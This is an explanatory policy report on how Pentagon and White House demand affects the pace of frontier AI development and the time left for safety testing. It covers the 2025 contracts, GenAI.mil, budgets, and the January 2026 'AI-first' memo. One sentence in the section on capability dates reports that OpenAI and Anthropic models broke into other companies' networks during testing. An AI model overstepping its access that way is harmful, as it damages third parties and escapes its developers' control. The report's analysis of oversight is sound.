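# How military and state demand affects the pace and safety of frontier AI development

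## What governments want from frontier AI, and what "less time for safety" means

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write text and software, interpret images, answer questions and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on its own, whereas older AI programs did a single job such as recognising faces. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power and skilled labour that only a few companies, called frontier developers, attempt it. The four that matter most to the US military's early purchases are Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google (Gemini), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and xAI (Grok).

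Governments use purchases, funding, help with infrastructure and sometimes orders to get what these companies make, and together these actions are state demand. The best documented part comes from the Pentagon, the US Department of Defense. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) explains that the department has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025.

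A state can be a developer's customer, funder, tester or director. As a customer, it pays for access to existing models. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) describes a civilian agreement with the General Services Administration, a federal purchasing agency, that cuts the licence fee for public bodies from $15 per user per month to nothing and halves the price of usage. As a funder, the state pays for research and development, or helps with land, power and chips. As a tester, it examines models before the developer releases them or before its own staff rely on them. As a director, it could tell developers what to build or replace their competing efforts with one centralised project. In the United States, direction in that full sense is still a proposal, but the government already plays the other three roles, which overlap in the Pentagon's first large agreements with the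 frontier developers.

### The contracts of July 2025

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. OpenAI's agreement dated from the month before. According to the announcement (CDAO, 2025), the awards were meant to speed up the adoption of advanced AI and, in particular, to develop "agentic AI workflows", meaning sequences of tasks that a model carries out with little step-by-step instruction.

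A ceiling is the most the government may spend, and the sums it committed at signing were far smaller. The Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists $1,999,998 each for Anthropic, Google and AIQ Phase LLC (apparently the company behind the xAI award), about one per cent of the ceiling. Breaking Defense (2025) had reported a similar figure for OpenAI. The money came from research and development funds and was awarded through an "other transaction agreement", a flexible contract for prototypes that is exempt from many ordinary procurement rules. HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, shows that by the end of March 2026 the Pentagon had extended OpenAI's agreement by a year, to June 2027, and raised its value by one dollar.

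That record may well be incomplete. The fullest view of the deals, The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, draws on more than 400 pages that the news site obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. Later versions of the contracts add deliverables whose descriptions the government blacked out.

The Pentagon bought prototypes, which were trial versions of military tools built on the companies' models. Anthropic said it would produce working prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data". Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts a finished model to a narrower purpose. In public, the companies mostly emphasised administrative uses. OpenAI mentioned health care for service members, data on procurement programmes, and cyber defence. The official award notices listed "warfighting" alongside business functions, and the contracts that The Intercept obtained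 call for tools to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The applications range from logistics and intelligence to automated decision-making and combat.

Under the agreements, the companies would also brief officials on how their models perform and where the technology is heading. The Pentagon could share test data, plans, and briefings on missions and threats "to inform development / release of technologies". This clause may affect the time available for safety work more than the contract price does, because it gives the Pentagon a way to influence what developers build and when they release it. The documents do not show that any developer changed a decision because of it.

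One of the services was aimed at safety. All four companies agreed to supply "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which their specialists would try to predict the dangers of coming models so that the Pentagon could prepare for them. The contracts justify this sensibly on the grounds that frontier developers know better than anyone what they will build next. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, is chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the AI industry's power. She told The Intercept that a company reporting on the risks of its own products has a conflict of interest, and that the forecasts so far have offered little evidence. She wants independent assessment instead. Her objection is strongest if officials treat a forecast as proof that a model is safe. Independent testers could still use a developer's warnings to decide where to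 look, but the contracts don't specify whether the Pentagon would use the forecasts as proof of safety or as a guide for testing.

The Pentagon also did not say how far it had examined the models before it signed. When DefenseScoop asked about this for *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, an official replied that the department would assess "both the opportunities and risks" during the prototyping and manage risk throughout. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thought the answer was a missed opportunity. He wanted a plain commitment to test and evaluation, the military's formal process for checking that a system works and is safe enough to field.

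### GenAI.mil and the Super Intelligence Office

The prototypes were for specialised work. The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil for everybody else in December 2025. It is a secure website where military personnel, civilian staff and contractors can use commercial models. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, promised to put AI on the desktops of three million people within the week. Gemini was the first model available. According to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026), the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT on 31 August 2026. It did not add Claude, because it had fallen out with Anthropic over limits on the model's use.

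The Defense Department's workforce adopted generative AI quickly. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said in September 2026 that about 80,000 people in the department had used generative AI when the second Trump administration began, and that 1.7 million had now used GenAI.mil, about half a million of them more or less daily. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, also reports Mazol's plan to extend frontier models to the secret and top-secret networks. The total is uncertain because within a day or so Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported that higher figure from another official, and one week's users cannot outnumber all users to date. On either figure, most of the workforce has tried the service.

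ChatGPT's arrival on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil is a rare example of how long a model can wait between being available and entering government service. Officials said in December that it would come soon, and in June OpenAI expected it to debut in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*). It appeared about eight weeks after that, following "months of security testing" (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). The clearance it needed, Impact Level 5, concerns whether a computing environment protects sensitive unclassified data. It does not cover alignment, which is how far a model's behaviour matches what its developers and legitimate users intend, so a model could be cleared and still be poorly aligned.

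The office that signed the 2025 contracts became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026, under an executive order of 29 September that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) notes that the order gives the new term the same scope as the existing legal definition of AI. The name therefore does not mean that the office has a system that surpasses human intelligence in general, which is what "superintelligence" usually means. The office's job is to give the armed forces AI tools "at speed and scale", according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). It also supports the Maven Smart System, the software that commanders use to combine intelligence and follow a battle.

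The office's projects suggest what the military hopes to get from AI. Besides GenAI.mil, Department of War pages describe AI-enabled simulation, AI agents for office work, and Open Arsenal, a project meant to turn intelligence about enemy technology into weapons "in hours, not years". Outsiders now have less information about who is responsible for this work. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) found that after the name change, the office's website listed only its two most senior officials, and spokespeople would not confirm who runs Maven.

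### Three dates

The Pentagon plainly wants speed, among other things. Whether this kind of speed leaves less time for safety depends on which date "less time" refers to, and there are at least three possibilities.

One is the date, C, on which somebody first builds a model with a given dangerous capability, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks without human help. Some risks begin on that day, before any customer has the model. A thief could copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or a test could go wrong. Tests have already gone wrong on a small scale. The Intercept reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during testing.

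A later date, U, is when an organisation starts using the model for high-stakes work, where a mistake could kill people or badly mislead those in command. Shanahan's examples were analysing intelligence and drafting operational plans. U is hard to pinpoint. Khlaaf pointed out to DefenseScoop that administrative tasks feed into mission-critical decisions, so a model approved for paperwork may end up being used for high-stakes work without anyone deciding that it should.

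The remaining date, M, is when the safety methods for testing, aligning, monitoring and securing the model are adequate for that capability in that use. "Adequate" is a judgement, and the standard is lower for filling in travel forms than for choosing targets.

The safety timeline, the time available for safety work, can therefore run up to C or up to U. If L is the lag between them, so that U = C + L, then the margin before high-stakes use is

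U − M = C + L − M.

A positive margin means that the methods are ready before serious use begins. A negative one means that use begins without them.

An invented example shows how the parts interact. Suppose that without state demand, the capability would arrive in month 36, adequate safety methods would be ready in month 38, and high-stakes use would begin in month 40. Now suppose that demand brings the capability forward by one month and cuts the lag before use from four months to one, while safety research continues at the same pace.

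| Invented example | Without state demand | With state demand |
|---|---|---|
| Capability first built (C) | month 36 | month 35 |
| Lag before high-stakes use (L) | 4 months | 1 month |
| High-stakes use begins (U) | month 40 | month 36 |
| Adequate methods ready (M) | month 38 | month 38 |
| Margin before use (U − M) | +2 months | −2 months |

Without the demand, use begins two months after the methods are ready, but with it, use begins two months before. Faster development accounts for only one of the four months lost, and the shorter lag accounts for the other three. Asking only whether government money speeds up AI research would therefore miss most of the change. These proportions are also invented, and in reality faster development could account for most of the loss.

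The example also shows that, even with a good margin at U, the capability can exist before adequate methods do. This gap lasts two months without state demand and three months with it. If the main danger is theft of the weights or an accident inside the developer, waiting before military use does little to help.

The date M can also change. A government could bring it forward by paying for safety research or by sharing what it knows about threats. In the example, methods ready in month 36 would arrive just in time for the earlier use, and methods ready in month 34 would restore the old two-month margin. A government could also delay M if safety staff move to customers' projects or if secrecy keeps one developer's findings from the others. M also depends partly on C, because researchers can do some safety work only on a model that already has the capability in question. An earlier C may therefore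 make M earlier too, but by fewer months, because some of the work needs calendar time however early the model arrives.

All of these changes are relative to what would have happened without state demand. Frontier developers have commercial customers and rivals, and would be building stronger models even if the Pentagon bought nothing, so state demand is responsible only for the months it adds or takes away.

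### Two hypotheses

On one view, state demand leaves less time for safety. Money and official urgency bring C forward, the wish to field models quickly shortens L, and companies competing for government business have a reason to drop precautions that a rival will skip. Officials' language gives this view some support. Graham reports that Cameron Stanley, who heads the Super Intelligence Office, answered calls for a slowdown in AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", and an unnamed official told Vincent that the department was "moving at wartime speed". Khlaaf saw the same tendency in the 2025 contracts. She argued that proper test and evaluation takes much longer than the awards had allowed, and that the Pentagon had recently halved the office that oversees operational testing.

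The opposing view is that state demand brings oversight, which allows more time for safety work or makes better use of the time available. A military buyer has a formal testing process and a strong interest in weapons that do what their operators intend. It can see classified threats that a company cannot, and it can refuse to field a model that fails. The months ChatGPT spent waiting for GenAI.mil are a modest example of a delay caused by a government customer. Shanahan noted that the White House, in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, told agencies to evaluate frontier systems for national security risks. He said real assurance might involve companies sharing their internal test results and the government being able to run its own tests.

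The two views can both be right if they concern different dates. A contract might speed up one model's deployment while funding research that makes the next model safer. A testing rule that delays the Pentagon's use of a model may not affect when a developer first builds the capability.

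## Whether government money and infrastructure speed up frontier AI

Government money could bring forward the date when somebody first builds a dangerous capability (C in the previous section) if it pays for work that would otherwise happen later or not at all. The Pentagon's contracts with the frontier developers are tiny compared with the developers' other income, though large compared with an ordinary research grant.

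### What the contracts are worth to the developers

Anthropic says its 2025 agreement runs for two years, the same as OpenAI's. If the Pentagon spent up to the $200 million ceiling on each agreement at an even rate, the two companies would together receive $200 million a year. Their combined annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had reached $100 billion by July 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). The two contracts would therefore provide at most 0.2 per cent of the companies' revenue. The true share may be much lower, since the Pentagon committed only a small fraction of each ceiling at signing.

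The contracts look smaller still beside the companies' growth. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, puts the combined revenue figure at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in August. At that pace, revenue grows by 0.2 per cent about every nine hours. The newsletter also describes a loop in which better models bring in revenue, which pays for the computing power to make better models. If progress simply followed revenue, full payment of both contracts would move the two companies ahead by less than half a day.

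This comparison leaves out some government business. OpenAI signed a further agreement on 27 February 2026 that opened the military's classified networks to its models. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes a partly blacked-out version, and the agreement's value is undisclosed. Intelligence agencies also buy models, often through another company. Anthropic's custom "Claude Gov" models run on Amazon's cloud, and the software firm Palantir builds Claude into systems on classified networks. You and Bye point out that when a customer buys through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own cut.

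Fuller figures for one company come from the lawsuit Anthropic filed in March 2026 to stop the Pentagon from blacklisting it. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* lists the potential losses that executives estimated for the court, which include expected business as well as signed contracts. The table compares these estimates with two figures for Anthropic's revenue. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Nears $20 Billion Revenue Run Rate Amid Pentagon Feud* (2026) put it at $19 billion a year in early March, and You and Bye put it at $65 billion at the end of July.

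| Government business | Amount per year | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceilings of the two 2025 contracts | $200 million | OpenAI and Anthropic, July 2026 | 0.2% |
| Anthropic's existing and expected defence contracts | over $150 million | Anthropic, March 2026 | 0.8% |
| All public-sector revenue Anthropic expected in 2026 | over $500 million | Anthropic, March 2026 | 2.6% |
| The same | over $500 million | Anthropic, July 2026 | 0.8% |

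The executives wanted the court to act, so they had reason to make the government's business look large, but the direct sums are small. A government can evidently cause a developer to lose far more revenue than its own contracts bring in. The executives' biggest estimate, a loss of "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026, depended on private customers also pulling back, and one financial technology firm had already halved a $10 million contract.

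The following months were a rough test of whether a frontier developer needs military customers. President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, and by mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other suppliers (Fortune, 2026). Between early March and the end of July, Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled. It might have grown faster without the dispute, but losing most of its business with its largest government customer did not stop the company from growing at a record pace.

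### What the Pentagon's AI budget buys

The Pentagon seeks much larger sums in its $1.5 trillion budget request for fiscal year 2027 (October 2026 to September 2027). The request includes $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops drones and other unmanned systems and received $225.9 million the year before. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) puts the increase at 24,070 per cent. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) gives a wider total of $75 billion, which includes defences against drones.

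Very little of this looks like spending on frontier models. An official told Task & Purpose that $53.6 billion would cover "all unmanned efforts", including procurement, maintenance, training and sustainment. Those categories mostly cover machines and the people who maintain them, and the published totals don't list frontier models separately. Some of the money would buy software, though. Jules Hurst, a Pentagon budget official, told reporters that the group was already working with companies to test "orchestration tools for autonomy", programs that coordinate many machines at once, and giving the companies live feedback (DefenseScoop, 2026). A frontier model could form part of such a program, but a small specialised model may work better on a drone with limited power.

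Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security estimated in an October 2025 interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that about one per cent of the defence budget, or roughly $10 billion a year, goes to AI of all kinds. Scharre led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. He thinks that countries are competing over who can put AI to use, and that spending matters less. If he is right, the budget mainly affects L, the lag before high-stakes use.

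How much of the request Congress will grant is also uncertain. Only $1 billion of the $54.6 billion is in the regular budget. The rest depends on a further $350 billion for defence, which MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, says would have to come from a separate "reconciliation" bill. *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* (McDougall, 2026) reports that three of the four congressional committees involved had marked up the request by August. The Senate's version keeps part of the plan by moving nearly $69 billion of the one-time money into regular funding, across all kinds of weapons, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*.

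Military funding is less secure for software than for hardware. In *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, Lackey (2026) complains that the White House ordered rapid adoption of AI in early June and then, on 24 June, asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency funds without a dedicated line for AI software. Military commands mostly buy such software from their operating budgets, which also pay for training and maintenance, and the war with Iran had drained those budgets. Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells planning software to the military, and he discloses this. His account of how the commands pay for software is still a good reason not to count a presidential directive as a purchase.

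### A first buyer and a late one

Military money plays a small part in the frontier AI industry, but it has launched an industry before. The standard example is the integrated circuit, a chip that carries many transistors on one piece of silicon. Engineers at Texas Instruments and Fairchild Semiconductor invented it in 1958 and 1959, largely at their own companies' expense. Early chips cost far more than the separate parts they replaced, and few civilian firms wanted them. The Air Force wanted them to guide its Minuteman II missile, and NASA wanted them for the computer that steered the Apollo spacecraft, because both cared more about size and reliability than about price. The economist John Tilton, in *International Diffusion of Technology* (1971), estimated that the US government bought all of the country's integrated circuit output in 1962 and 37 per cent of it in 1968. The average price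 fell from $50 to $2.33 over those six years.

Early orders can greatly reduce costs because manufacturers learn by making things. Suppose the cost of a chip falls by 20 per cent each time total output doubles. A customer who buys the first thousand chips takes the maker through about ten doublings, which cuts the cost by nearly 90 per cent. The same order placed after the industry has made a million chips adds 0.1 per cent to total output and cuts the cost by about 0.03 per cent. An early order also gives investors a reason to fund a factory.

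Companies and the public were already paying for chatbots and coding tools when the Pentagon signed its frontier AI contracts in 2025. Even before that boom, *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023), a doctoral thesis on defence procurement, observed that commercial industry funds most AI development, whereas national security needs had driven other military technologies. The Pentagon could still be the first buyer of something narrower. Few civilians need software that directs a swarm of armed drones, so state demand might greatly speed up that capability while barely affecting general models.

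The Pentagon has also tried to buy machine intelligence before there was a working product to improve. From 1983 to 1993, its research agency, DARPA, spent about $1 billion on the Strategic Computing programme. The planned results included a driverless vehicle for the Army, an automated assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help the Navy manage battles (Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, *Strategic Computing*, 2002). The programme helped to advance parallel computing, in which many processors share a task, but it did not produce the machine intelligence it sought. DARPA had set a timetable for discoveries that researchers did not yet know how to make, and the computers of the time were very weak by later standards.

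The two programmes differ in too many ways to be a controlled comparison. For example, one mostly bought finished parts, while the other mostly paid for research. But in the 1960s the technology already worked and needed a paying customer, which the government could be. The 1980s programme lacked ideas and computing power, and a billion dollars was not enough to get them. Frontier developers in 2026 have a working product and plenty of customers, so a government that wants to speed them up has to supply something else they lack.

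### How far public research money draws in private money

*The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, by Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen, uses defence research to test whether public research money replaces private research or adds to it. The paper draws on data on industries in the OECD countries over more than two decades and on individual firms in France. A correlation between public and private research spending can't settle the question, because governments may favour industries that are already growing.

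Their solution relies on national defence budgets rising and falling for political and military reasons that have little to do with any one industry's prospects. When a defence research budget grows, industries that usually get a large share of it, such as aerospace, gain more than those that get little. The economists used this predicted gain, instead of the actual funding, to estimate the effect. They found that a 10 per cent rise in government-funded research leads, on average, to a rise of roughly 5 per cent (the estimates in successive versions run from about 4 to 6) in research that companies pay for themselves, which is an elasticity of about 0.5. Companies employed more researchers and also paid them more.

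This is good evidence that defence research can speed up an industry, but the figure does not carry over well to frontier AI. An elasticity relates percentages. To turn it into dollars, one multiplies it by the ratio of private to public research:

extra private dollars per public dollar = elasticity × (private research ÷ public research)

Where companies spend twice as much as the government, an elasticity of 0.5 means that each additional public dollar brings in one more private dollar, which is believable. At a ratio of 500 to one, like that between the two developers' revenue and their contracts, the same elasticity would mean $250 more private spending for each additional public dollar. A Pentagon contract seems unlikely to have that effect. The estimate is an average over industries in which the government was a serious funder, so it is weak evidence about an industry in which the government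 pays for almost nothing.

### Land, power and the Genesis Mission

Frontier developers do not seem to be short of cash. Anthropic published a prospectus in October 2026 because it plans to sell shares to the public. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company had raised $141 billion, still held $131 billion of it, and had committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. Another $100 million a year would hardly change what such a company can afford. However, its data centres need land, a great deal of electricity, and permits, and governments have more control over those than over the company's funds.

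The US government has used that control. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, for projects that need more than 100 megawatts of new power. It directed agencies to shorten environmental reviews, look for suitable federal land, including on military bases, and prepare financial support such as loans and tax incentives. The Department of Energy then named four of its sites for data centres and power plants, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and the Idaho National Laboratory. The national security memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, also has provisions on computing.

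Faster permits speed up a project only if permits are what is delaying it. Suppose a data centre needs 12 months for permits, 20 for building and 30 for its grid connection, and all three start at once. The centre opens in month 30, even if the government halves the permit time. If the government gets the grid connection finished in month 24, the centre opens six months early. Speeding up the power supply and its permits is therefore likely to matter more than reviewing the building itself quickly. Support of this kind also reaches several developers at once and lasts for years, so it has a better chance of changing C than any contract with one company.

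President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a more direct scientific effort, by executive order in November 2025 and put the Department of Energy in charge. The department is to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers, the government's scientific data and AI models into one platform for research in fields such as energy, materials and biology. A month after the order, it announced agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The order supplied no new money and made the work depend on funding from Congress.

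The mission could speed up frontier AI in two ways. Developers might learn from scientific data they could not otherwise get, and AI-assisted research might lead to better chips or cheaper power, though these would take years to reach a data centre. For now, the mission mostly applies existing models to scientific problems. Some of this work began earlier. Anthropic announced in July 2025 that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory would offer Claude to more than 10,000 staff, for research that includes nuclear deterrence. Such projects have a clearer effect on when high-stakes use begins than on when a stronger general model arrives.

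### What investors expect from the state

A government can also affect private lending without spending any money of its own. If lenders believe the government will not let a frontier developer fail, they will charge that developer less interest. On $100 billion of debt, a rate one percentage point lower saves $1 billion a year, five times what the two 2025 contracts could pay.

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested in November 2025 that a federal "backstop" could make it cheaper to finance chips. She withdrew the remark within a day, and David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, said there would be no federal bailout for the industry. Investors may not have believed him, since governments have rescued companies after promising not to.

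Expected government business seems to attract capital to younger defence companies. Venture capitalists used to avoid start-ups that depended on the government because politics and procurement were too unpredictable, but Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) reports that many have dropped that caution in recent years. Lackey notes that defence technology firms still receive less than one per cent of the Pentagon's contract dollars despite heavy private investment. Their investors evidently expect the Pentagon to buy more in future.

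Frontier developers have had a more mixed experience. Anthropic's finance chief told the court in March that the government's actions would make it more expensive to raise funds. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warns investors in its prospectus that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends. The article also counts possible nationalisation among the political risks. An analyst told Fortune in June that anyone who bet on these companies should have seen government intervention coming. The state's interest can raise the cost of capital as well as lower it. Anthropic's $141 billion suggests that neither effect has been large enough to determine whether a leading developer gets funding.

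### Staff and computing power that go to military work

Government work might even slow general progress. An engineer adapting Claude for a classified network isn't improving the next Claude, and a chip used to answer soldiers' questions can't train a new model at the same time. Military customers can also be hard to work with. Bowne ranks the Pentagon's contract law and procurement practices among the biggest obstacles to working with it, though the business leaders he surveyed and interviewed at AI firms still thought it an attractive customer.

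The economist Austan Goolsbee found a related cost in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998). Because the supply of researchers grows slowly, much of a rise in government research spending goes into higher salaries, and companies that get no government money must then pay their staff more too. Goolsbee calculated that studies which ignore this may overstate the benefit of the spending by 30 to 50 per cent. Moretti and his colleagues saw a real rise in the number of researchers, and so found a smaller role for wages. Goolsbee's concern seems to fit frontier AI better, because a few companies compete for a small number of experienced people.

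At the present scale, though, this diversion of staff and computing power probably slows frontier development as little as government money speeds it up. A customer that supplies about one per cent of revenue is unlikely to occupy a large part of the staff, and fine-tuning a finished model takes far less computing power than training a new one. The effect would be stronger if the military wanted the few researchers who lead the work on new models. If it took safety specialists instead, it would delay work on safety methods (M).

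### What a six-week delay does to the date

A recent training delay at Anthropic helps show how much small changes at one company matter. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported the announcement, and *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. The company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay.

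The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, used its computer model of AI progress to estimate the effect of Anthropic's 42-day delay to one training run. In the median result, dangerous capabilities arrived two to three days later, which is about 5 to 7 per cent of the length of the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, adds that the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is probably small mainly because Anthropic did not stop its research. Its staff can keep improving their methods with the models they already have, so the run can start from a better position in January. Other developers carry on as before.

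Amodei calls the same six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland are measuring different things. A company can lose its lead through a six-week delay, but C may hardly move if a rival is close behind. For Anthropic's own next model, the delay gives the safety staff up to six more weeks to work on securing the weights before that model exists, even though the world gains only a few days.

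The group's estimates for a different measure are much larger. In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the proposal is a "waiting period" during which a company may not use a much stronger new model to improve future ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version, and Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days as a legal rule. Lifland gives these median results:

| Measure | What it postpones | Modelled delay |
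|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks |
| The same | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months |
| The same | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |

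The 14-day wait has a larger effect than the six-week delay because it recurs with every AI model and interrupts the use of AI to build better AI. These figures all come from one group's model and are medians of very wide ranges, so the contrast between them is more reliable than any single number.

If the model is roughly right and also applies when a company speeds up, a contract that let one developer start one training run a week early would bring dangerous capabilities forward by less than a day. The 2025 contracts are far too small to speed up a company with $131 billion in hand by even that much. A lasting increase in the electricity supply could have a larger effect, because it could enlarge every later training run at every company that gets a share of it.

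## What military contract terms do to testing and model behaviour

Government money barely affects when somebody first builds a dangerous capability (C). The Pentagon's contract terms have more influence over L, the lag between that date and high-stakes use. The lag has three parts. A developer spends some time on a finished model before releasing it (a). The Pentagon then needs time to get the released model onto its networks (b), and its staff need time to move from harmless tasks to serious ones (c):

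L = a + b + c

Useful safety work can happen at three stages. The developer looks for dangerous behaviour before release, government testers and security staff examine the model before they install it, and users learn from routine work where it fails. Two orders from 2026 mainly shorten the second and third stages.

### The strategy memo of January 2026

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the armed forces to become an "AI-first" fighting force. His memo treats military AI as a race in which "speed wins" (Department of War, 2026).

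Hegseth told the Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to be in use "within 30 days of public release", and he made this "a primary procurement criterion" for future purchases. If the Pentagon keeps to this, troops will have each new model within about a month of its release. If testers started work at release and needed two months to evaluate a model properly, half of their work would take place after troops had begun to use it. If they needed five months and the developer released a new model every three, the Pentagon would replace each model before they had finished testing it.

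The 30-day rule leaves more room for testing than it appears to. The 30 days start at public release, so testers with earlier access can begin before then, and a developer that postpones a release for safety reasons loses nothing under the rule. Newer models may also be safer, because developers fix weaknesses they found in older ones. The Pentagon is also far from meeting its own target, as the delay in adding ChatGPT to GenAI.mil showed, although updating a model already on the platform should be faster than installing one for the first time.

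Hegseth also wanted to eliminate "blockers to data sharing, Authorizations to Operate (ATOs), test and evaluation and certification". An authorisation to operate is the security approval that software needs before it can run on a military network. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which implies that testing and certification are themselves such policies, though the blockers could also mean whatever holds up testing, such as a shortage of test sites. An official who reads testing itself as a blocker will treat a tester's request for another month as an obstacle to remove.

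Under the memo, such officials can take their complaint to a monthly "Barrier Removal Board", which reports to the Pentagon's chief technology officer and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Congress requires operational testing for major weapons programmes by law, so the board can't waive it for a new bomber. But chatbot licences and software prototypes are not major weapons programmes, and most of the rules on testing them are probably the Pentagon's own policies. The board therefore has the most power over the kind of product that frontier developers sell. The memo does not require the board to publish its waivers or give reasons for them.

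An "any lawful use" clause also affects c. It lets the government use a developer's models for anything the law permits, whatever the developer's usage policy says. Hegseth gave the Pentagon's purchasing chief 180 days, until about 8 July, to put this language into every contract for AI services. Anthropic's refusal to accept it led to the company's break with the Pentagon. Without the clause, a developer could approve a model for summarising reports but withhold it from targeting until it had better evidence that the model was reliable enough. The clause lets the military move from one use to the other on the same day. A use can be lawful and still premature, since the law rarely specifies how often a model may be wrong. Supporters can fairly reply that elected governments, not companies, should decide how an army fights, but a government making that decision would still lack the evidence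 about reliability.

The memo's best-known sentence, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", gives officials one less reason to wait, whichever meaning of "alignment" was intended. Hegseth did not define the word. In an AI strategy it most naturally means how far models behave as intended, but the sentence appears in a paragraph about cycle times, and in a large bureaucracy "alignment" can also mean agreement between offices.

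Hegseth's claim compares the wrong quantities when applied to AI models. The decision should depend on whether another month of safety work would prevent more harm than a month's delay would cause, and the answer varies with the use. Hegseth is probably right about a model that fills in travel forms, but for one that proposes targets, it depends on how bad the model's errors are and what the troops would use instead. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) quotes his best argument, from a November 2025 speech: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." A failed purchase costs money, whereas soldiers who lack a tool may die. This trade makes sense when a bad product fails before anyone relies on it. A misaligned model that works well in demonstrations but fails in combat increases the operational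 risk he wants to reduce.

The memo's reporting rules also favour speed. Project leaders must report every month on "deployment velocity" and cycle time, and the AI office will rank projects "by speed and impact". Future funding will depend mainly on how much a system is used and how it affects missions. An unreliable system might do badly on mission effect, but Hegseth did not ask for a measure of error rates or of behaviour under attack. A project leader who spends six weeks on extra tests will have to report the delay within a month, and may never be able to show that the tests helped.

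### What the presidential memorandum changed

President Trump's order of 5 June 2026 covers the intelligence agencies as well as the Pentagon. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) has four "pillars": adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under the adoption pillar, agencies must make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to their staff "without delay", which again shortens b. They must also remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

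The assurance pillar, by contrast, requires every AI system the agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and requires the agencies to test and evaluate it. The definitions are sensible. Robustness includes working outside the conditions the designers had in mind, and controllability means being able to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". The order also prioritises research on these properties, which could bring forward M, the date when adequate safety methods are ready.

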